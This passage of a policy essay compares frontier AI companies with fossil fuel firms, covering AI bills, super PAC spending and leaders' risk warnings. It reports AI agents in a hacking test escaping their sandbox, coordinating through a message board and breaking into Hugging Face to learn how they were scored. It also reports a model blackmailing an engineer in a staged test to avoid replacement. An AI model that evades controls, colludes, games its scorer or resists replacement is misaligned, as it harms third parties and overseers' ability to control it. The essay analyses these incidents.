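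Anthropic's spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated openly since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise the bill after the criticism. Its head of federal affairs said the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough". Hashim traces the draft to Anthropic's fear of a hostile administration. The company had reason to worry that officials would single it out when using a new power, but the bill's protections against unfair orders would also shield every developer from justified ones.

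### The December 2026 proposals

By early December, three bills had been introduced in Congress or were close to it. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, though Obernolte had not formally joined her. Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act.

| Proposal | Who tests models | Power to stop a model | Stronger state laws |
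|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Self-certified evaluators | A federal court, at the government's request | Overridden for frontier AI |
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent organisations | The government | Kept |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | The government must approve each advanced model before release | Kept |
| SAFE AI | Government staff inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Kept |

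The SAFE AI Act would require the most of companies. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. A federal testing centre could require limits on how quickly capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Most measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long time in AI, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

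In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argued that companies "write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments". Maloy made a more conservative argument, that companies should show they have done their homework and that Utah should be free to set its own safeguards.

OpenAI endorsed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which overrode state laws, so its endorsement doesn't commit it to the new version. The evaluation gates that OpenAI requested in September resemble what Schiff and the SAFE AI sponsors propose, so the company would find it hard to call pre-release checks unworkable now. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so it would change less than it seems to. Anthropic's draft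 differs from all three bills on state laws and on who can stop a model.

### Political money

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums, as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. Leading the Future, the largest such network in AI, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The Brockmans gave as individuals, so their donations don't prove OpenAI's position.

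But it is hard to reconcile with the company's lobbying. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that OpenAI's chief strategist has promoted a state-by-state route to regulation as "reverse federalism", while its president helps pay for a campaign to override the states.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Fossil fuel companies also fought one another over particular rules, but no large oil company is known to have spent on this scale to elect supporters of stricter climate laws.

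The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million is 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

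Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. It spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won in safe races, but most of the money the PACs spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

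AI super PACs of every kind spent a total of $79 million on House and Senate races. That total excludes state elections, where Meta has concentrated its effort. In 2025 Meta set up committees to support state candidates friendly to AI, including one for California alone, and by early 2026 it planned to spend about $65 million through them. The company said that a patchwork of state rules threatened American leadership in AI.

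Most of the big donors' names are public, unlike those of the companies that paid for doubt about climate science through intermediaries, but it is less clear who received the money. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that the super PAC Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the Federal Election Commission that this hid which consultants and advertisers had done the work. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The commission didn't have enough members to rule.

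The spending hasn't yet brought about pre-emption, since none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. It may still have made some politicians more cautious, but it may also have backfired. Bores told The Intercept that it had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

### Pressure on critics

Leading the Future's campaign against Bores was also a warning to other legislators. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's super PACs as aiming to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Voters are free to reject such a campaign, and a group that opposes a law may reasonably oppose its author. The campaign's effect on other legislators is hard to measure, because those who quietly drop a bill leave no record of why.

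OpenAI's treatment of non-profits is more troubling. In 2025, as part of its defence against a lawsuit in which Musk challenged its plan to become a more conventional company, its lawyers sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven groups that had criticised it. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his home at dinner time. OpenAI wanted Encode's communications about SB 53 as well as information about any links to Musk.

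Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was funding Encode. Subpoenas are routine in large lawsuits, and the question about Musk was relevant. But Encode's messages about a state safety bill had no obvious connection to OpenAI's corporate structure, and some of the other groups had taken no part in the case. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great.

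There is no proof that OpenAI meant to silence anyone, but such a demand is a far greater burden on a small group than on OpenAI. A congressman's demands for records similarly took up the climate scientist Michael Mann's research time in 2005. Encode was still campaigning for stricter AI laws a year after OpenAI's demand.

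## How far does the comparison between fossil fuel and AI companies hold?

In 2018 Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, wrote two papers on whether AI companies might one day copy the cigarette makers. Both concern "superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than people. Baum explained in the institute's *October Newsletter* that the first paper sets out the problem and the second offers solutions.

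The first paper calls scepticism "politicised" when someone voices it in public for a purpose other than understanding the subject better. Baum wrote that companies might promote such doubt, without predicting that they would, and that it could work even better than it had for tobacco and oil. One reason is that the people who know AI best are building it, whereas experts outside the oil industry assess the danger of warming. Many respected computer scientists already doubted superintelligence, partly because earlier hype had cost their field its funding, so companies would have plenty of honest sceptics to quote. The uncertainty would also last, because the only conclusive test might itself be a catastrophe. AI companies that run search engines and social networks can also influence opinion in ways that an oil company can't.

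Baum found no such campaign in 2018. Of 45 projects then working on AI with general abilities, only two dismissed the danger. Baum also raised the possibility that companies would instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their green credentials.

Eight years later, the political spending has begun, but most of it funds arguments about cost, China and conflicting state laws. There are no publicly known cases of secret payments to promote doubt about AI risk.

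Companies' influence over information has grown, however, because people now ask chatbots their questions. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies. Mobil had to buy newspaper columns to get this kind of influence. The AI companies may not have intended it, and playing down controversies is different from casting doubt on catastrophic risk. Baum (2018), in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, put most weight on stopping false claims before they spread, because people find them hard to unlearn.

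| | Fossil fuel companies | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | Sound forecasts, decades before the worst harm | Records of models misbehaving, but no reliable forecast of catastrophe |
| State of the science | Cause settled, size of the damage less so | Experts disagree about whether catastrophe is likely |
| Who raises the alarm | Mainly outside scientists | Outside scholars first, then company leaders and staff |
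| Who gains | Owners of reserves, and people who use cheap energy | A few developers and their investors, and people who use AI |
| How harm arrives | Builds up with every tonne | Possibly all at once |

### Leaders who warn about their own product

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The oil industry equivalent would have been Exxon's chief executive telling the public in 1982 what the company told its managers in its briefing on the greenhouse effect.

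Staff went further in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among those who signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow development later and did not ask for a slowdown at the time.

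Critics suspect that AI companies' warnings are marketing, because a warning that a product could end civilisation also tells investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. AI Now Institute's *AI’s False Gods* (2025) says the promise of human-level AI is central to the companies' sales pitch and adds "a veneer of inevitability" to the debate. The warnings can also be much more drastic than the policies the companies request. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that Amodei expects "powerful AI" within one or two years, yet wants to start with transparency laws and base stricter rules on what they reveal. He prefers this order because overly detailed laws could end up as "safety theater". That is a fair worry, but two years leaves little time for a second round of laws.

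The worry about superintelligent AI is older than the AI companies, so they didn't invent it to sell chatbots, though they may have found it useful since. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and added that the machine would need to be docile enough for people to control. The blog post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) traces the modern version of the worry to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and notes that Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did.

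AI companies also publish unflattering test results in "system cards", the documents they release with new models to describe how they were tested. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 reported that in a staged scenario the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. But few customers read system cards, which can run to more than a hundred pages, and Exxon published its climate research too. ExxonMobil's critics object to the contrast between its journal papers and its advertisements. AI leaders, by contrast, give their warnings in interviews and Senate hearings, where far more people hear them.

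Actions that cost money are better evidence than either kind of statement. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused its own model training, and Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). In late August, OpenAI was still holding back its Astra model. Kahn (2026) noted in Fortune that Anthropic had also temporarily paused some training. These pauses were short but costly, and a company that was only posing would have had little reason to accept them. OpenAI also had urgent security problems to fix, so its pause is weaker evidence of what it would do without an accident.

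Sincerity and advantage can go together. An executive may truly fear the technology and also notice that saying so impresses investors and recruits.

### The charge that talk of catastrophe helps the industry

*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. If governments believe this, they may let the companies write the rules.

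_What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?_ (2026) adds that public fear helps the companies by diverting attention from harm that AI is already doing. It argues that this fear differs from an ordinary moral panic because much of it comes from the people who build the technology.

In the autumn of 2026, President Trump was promoting the phrase "super intelligence" at the United Nations, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". The policy analyst Amber Sinha made a related complaint in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026), writing that safety fears had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI that month and that this happens about once a year.

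There is good evidence against part of the distraction charge. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI make people care less about present problems. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about current harms. However, the experiments measured what individuals worry about, while Sinha's complaint is about how politicians and journalists spend their time, which is limited regardless of what voters think because a legislature can hold only so many hearings.

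Talk of extinction may also do little to move the public in any direction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it has not produced sustained public pressure, and that people grow more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. A cynic could say that companies can safely discuss extinction because it doesn't mobilise voters against them.

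The claim that regulation favours large firms rests on the fact that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller budget. If audits cost $5 million a year, they take 5% of the budget of a developer that spends $100 million and 0.05% of the budget of one that spends $10 billion. The usual answer is to exempt smaller developers, as most of the recent bills in Congress do. O'Sullivan's worry about who writes the rules is harder to answer. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let companies pay evaluators who certified themselves, as one would expect if legislators left the details to the industry.

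Still, investors and executives have spent heavily to defeat laws based on catastrophic risk, which is odd if talk of that risk helps the companies as much as critics suggest. Independent audits, incident reports and liability would also help with many of the present harms that the critics care about.

### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its own models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. Each AI agent, a model that can take actions on a computer, had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of the tasks were impossible.

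OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck then left messages for one another in a shared software store, used the store to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI with a third from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attackers seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Most already had the codes they needed, but their reasoning shows they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. The attack gained them nothing because the scorer did not check this.

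OpenAI had several chances to notice:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the board. On-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, the security team opened an investigation. It later rebuilt the store, which wiped the board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board.

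OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash didn't know about the board or understand what the agents' messages meant. It concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to act sooner. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for this kind of cheating. As with Exxon and Total, it is easier to prove that the company had the information than that its leaders had absorbed it. But OpenAI had about six weeks to consider the early signals, while Exxon had decades to consider its scientists' warnings.

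METR's report can't establish what managers knew. OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July, and excluded its own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says that, apart from the gaps it marks, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that a wish not to deter other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and editing. Even so, OpenAI gave outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within weeks of the accident, whereas researchers got the oil companies' files through leaks, archives and subpoenas, usually decades late.

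### What foreseeability means now

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and said it was one of 80 known incidents (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), but OpenAI had called it "unprecedented" in July (Fortune, 2026).

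Both words could be right, depending on what OpenAI is said to have foreseen. It could have foreseen that some AI agent would one day hack a real company, that its own agents would escape this particular test, or that they would attack Hugging Face. According to the lawsuit, it had warned the public about AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years. From late May, it had signs that its agents were getting out. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone there expected an attack on Hugging Face. In ordinary American negligence cases, a defendant usually needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, not the exact course of events. But California's claims rest on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance instead.

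*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the rest of the complaint. The state says that OpenAI knew certain models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment, with the usual safeguards deliberately removed. It also accuses the company of deceiving the public about its protections and answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. The state wants an order against unfair practices, repayment of money people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. No court has yet tested these claims.

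OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, and that the state was singling it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has found. The second point has some support, because Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during tests. Those incidents weaken the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, but any that happened before the July attack also made it easier to foresee.

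OpenAI's warnings don't protect it much against California's accusation that it misled people about its safeguards. An oil company could cite its mild statements about "risk" to show that the public knew of the danger. Because the accusation against OpenAI is about safeguards, its long record of warnings makes it look more careless. When a company is open about the danger, the most likely deception is a false assurance that the danger is under control. Oil companies used "responsible transition" as a similar assurance once they had accepted the science.

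The suit could also discourage companies from warning the public. If a court treats a company's public warnings as proof that it should have known better, lawyers will advise other companies to say less. Judges could reduce that danger by giving companies credit for prompt disclosure.

### Unsettled science and independent sceptics

Supran and colleagues could compare Exxon's forecasts with measured temperatures. Nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophe this way, because there is no series of past catastrophes to compare them with and no accepted theory of when a capable system would escape human control. Baum observed that climate projections rest on fairly simple physics, while forecasts about superintelligence rest on ideas about intelligence, which is much less well understood. An AI company therefore has no settled finding about extinction to hide, though it can hide test results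 and accidents.

The break-in tested part of the argument for concern. Agents got round technical controls, worked together and attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. The break-in did not show that agents would try to take power or harm people. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) rejects that reading but accepts that AI still poses risks.

The best-known independent sceptics accept more about AI than their opponents sometimes suppose. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. They called AI "normal" because they saw it as a tool rather than a new species, but they expected it to be transformative. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities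 to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If AI designs a drug in a day, for example, clinical trials still take years.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that many AI executives and many of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. The critics therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing AI can provide valuable time, but they would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand AI's failures and misuse. They consider resilience the most neglected defence.

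A company could quote this as a reason to be left alone, but that wouldn't make it manufactured doubt, and the way the three researchers work suggests that it isn't. Many forecasts of sudden, extreme progress assume that AI will automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and are testing it. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote, and they plan to repeat the trials with better models. Their tests could prove them wrong, whereas the American Petroleum Institute's 1998 plan defined victory by what citizens believed.

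A weakness in Kapoor and colleagues' view is that slow-moving institutions delay AI's benefits more reliably than its accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included an experimental model that OpenAI had never released, so it did damage without any customer adopting it. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that the attack is an argument for resilience, since stronger security at both companies would have limited it whatever the agents were trying to do.

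### Who gains, and how fast the harm comes

Many companies and governments own fuel reserves, but only a few companies build frontier models, so there are fewer to regulate. With so few companies, the rewards for each are large. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, argues that AI companies select leaders who believe in the technology's benefits, and that those leaders expect enormous personal rewards from continuing to develop it. It also argues that restraint has to be global, because a dangerous system built anywhere threatens everyone.

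A strict carbon law would permanently stop oil companies from selling some of their reserves, while a pause in AI development would mostly delay AI companies' income, though investors who paid for fast growth would still lose money. The executives also face different personal risks. An oil executive in 1985 could expect to die before the worst warming and to be rich enough to avoid much of the harm. AI executives who believe in the risk of extinction must think they are in danger along with everyone else. That gives them a strong personal reason for caution, but those who think a reckless competitor will otherwise build powerful AI first can persuade themselves that racing is safer.

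Warming gets worse with each tonne of CO2, so a government that acts late pays more but still prevents something. A loss of control over AI might leave no second chance, which changes the case for waiting. Suppose that acting costs 10, that catastrophe would cost 1,000, and that p is the chance that it will happen unless someone acts. If the government waits, there is a chance q that it gets a clear warning in time to spend the 10 and prevent the disaster. The expected cost of waiting is

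p × [10q + 1,000(1 − q)].

If p is 10%, waiting beats acting now only if q is above about 91%. If p is 1%, waiting is better with any chance of a warning. Someone who doubts that catastrophe is likely can therefore logically favour waiting, and much of the dispute is about p, which nobody can measure. The break-in is also relevant to q, because it gave the world a warning while the damage was still small, although OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings.

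### Signs of a turn towards doubt or delay

Secret payments to sceptics would be the clearest sign that the comparison holds. *The Closing Window* mentions one AI company that was "apparently" funding an AI-generated news site that set out to discredit critics. If so, the site was a front group, but attacking critics is different from paying people to cast doubt on the danger.

Research funding is harder to judge. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that companies are already manipulating research on digital technology, helped by loose rules on disclosing who paid for it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) calls it a red flag that some demands for more evidence before strict regulation come from authors with "conveniently hidden industry ties". Those authors may still be right that the evidence is thin. A clearer warning sign would be a company that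 pays for such work, conceals the payment, and has contrary findings in its own files.

It is hard for outsiders to tell when a company suppresses findings. A fall in reported accidents could mean that models are behaving better or that companies have stopped reporting. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log every incident and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. With such logs, outsiders could tell why reports had fallen. Without them, worrying signs would include less detailed system cards, tighter limits on outside reviews, and executives who stop mentioning dangers that their staff still discuss in private. California's claim that OpenAI withheld details of its incidents is also worth following.

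Delay would look more respectable than doubt. When OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter, it said the world would need to slow AI down "at some point in the future", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Mobil's proposed "fact-finding period" in 1997 was just as open-ended, because Mobil never said which facts would end it. A company that means to slow down can say in advance which test result would make it stop. If it reaches that result and then rewrites the test, it is doing what Shell did when it dropped its 2035 target.
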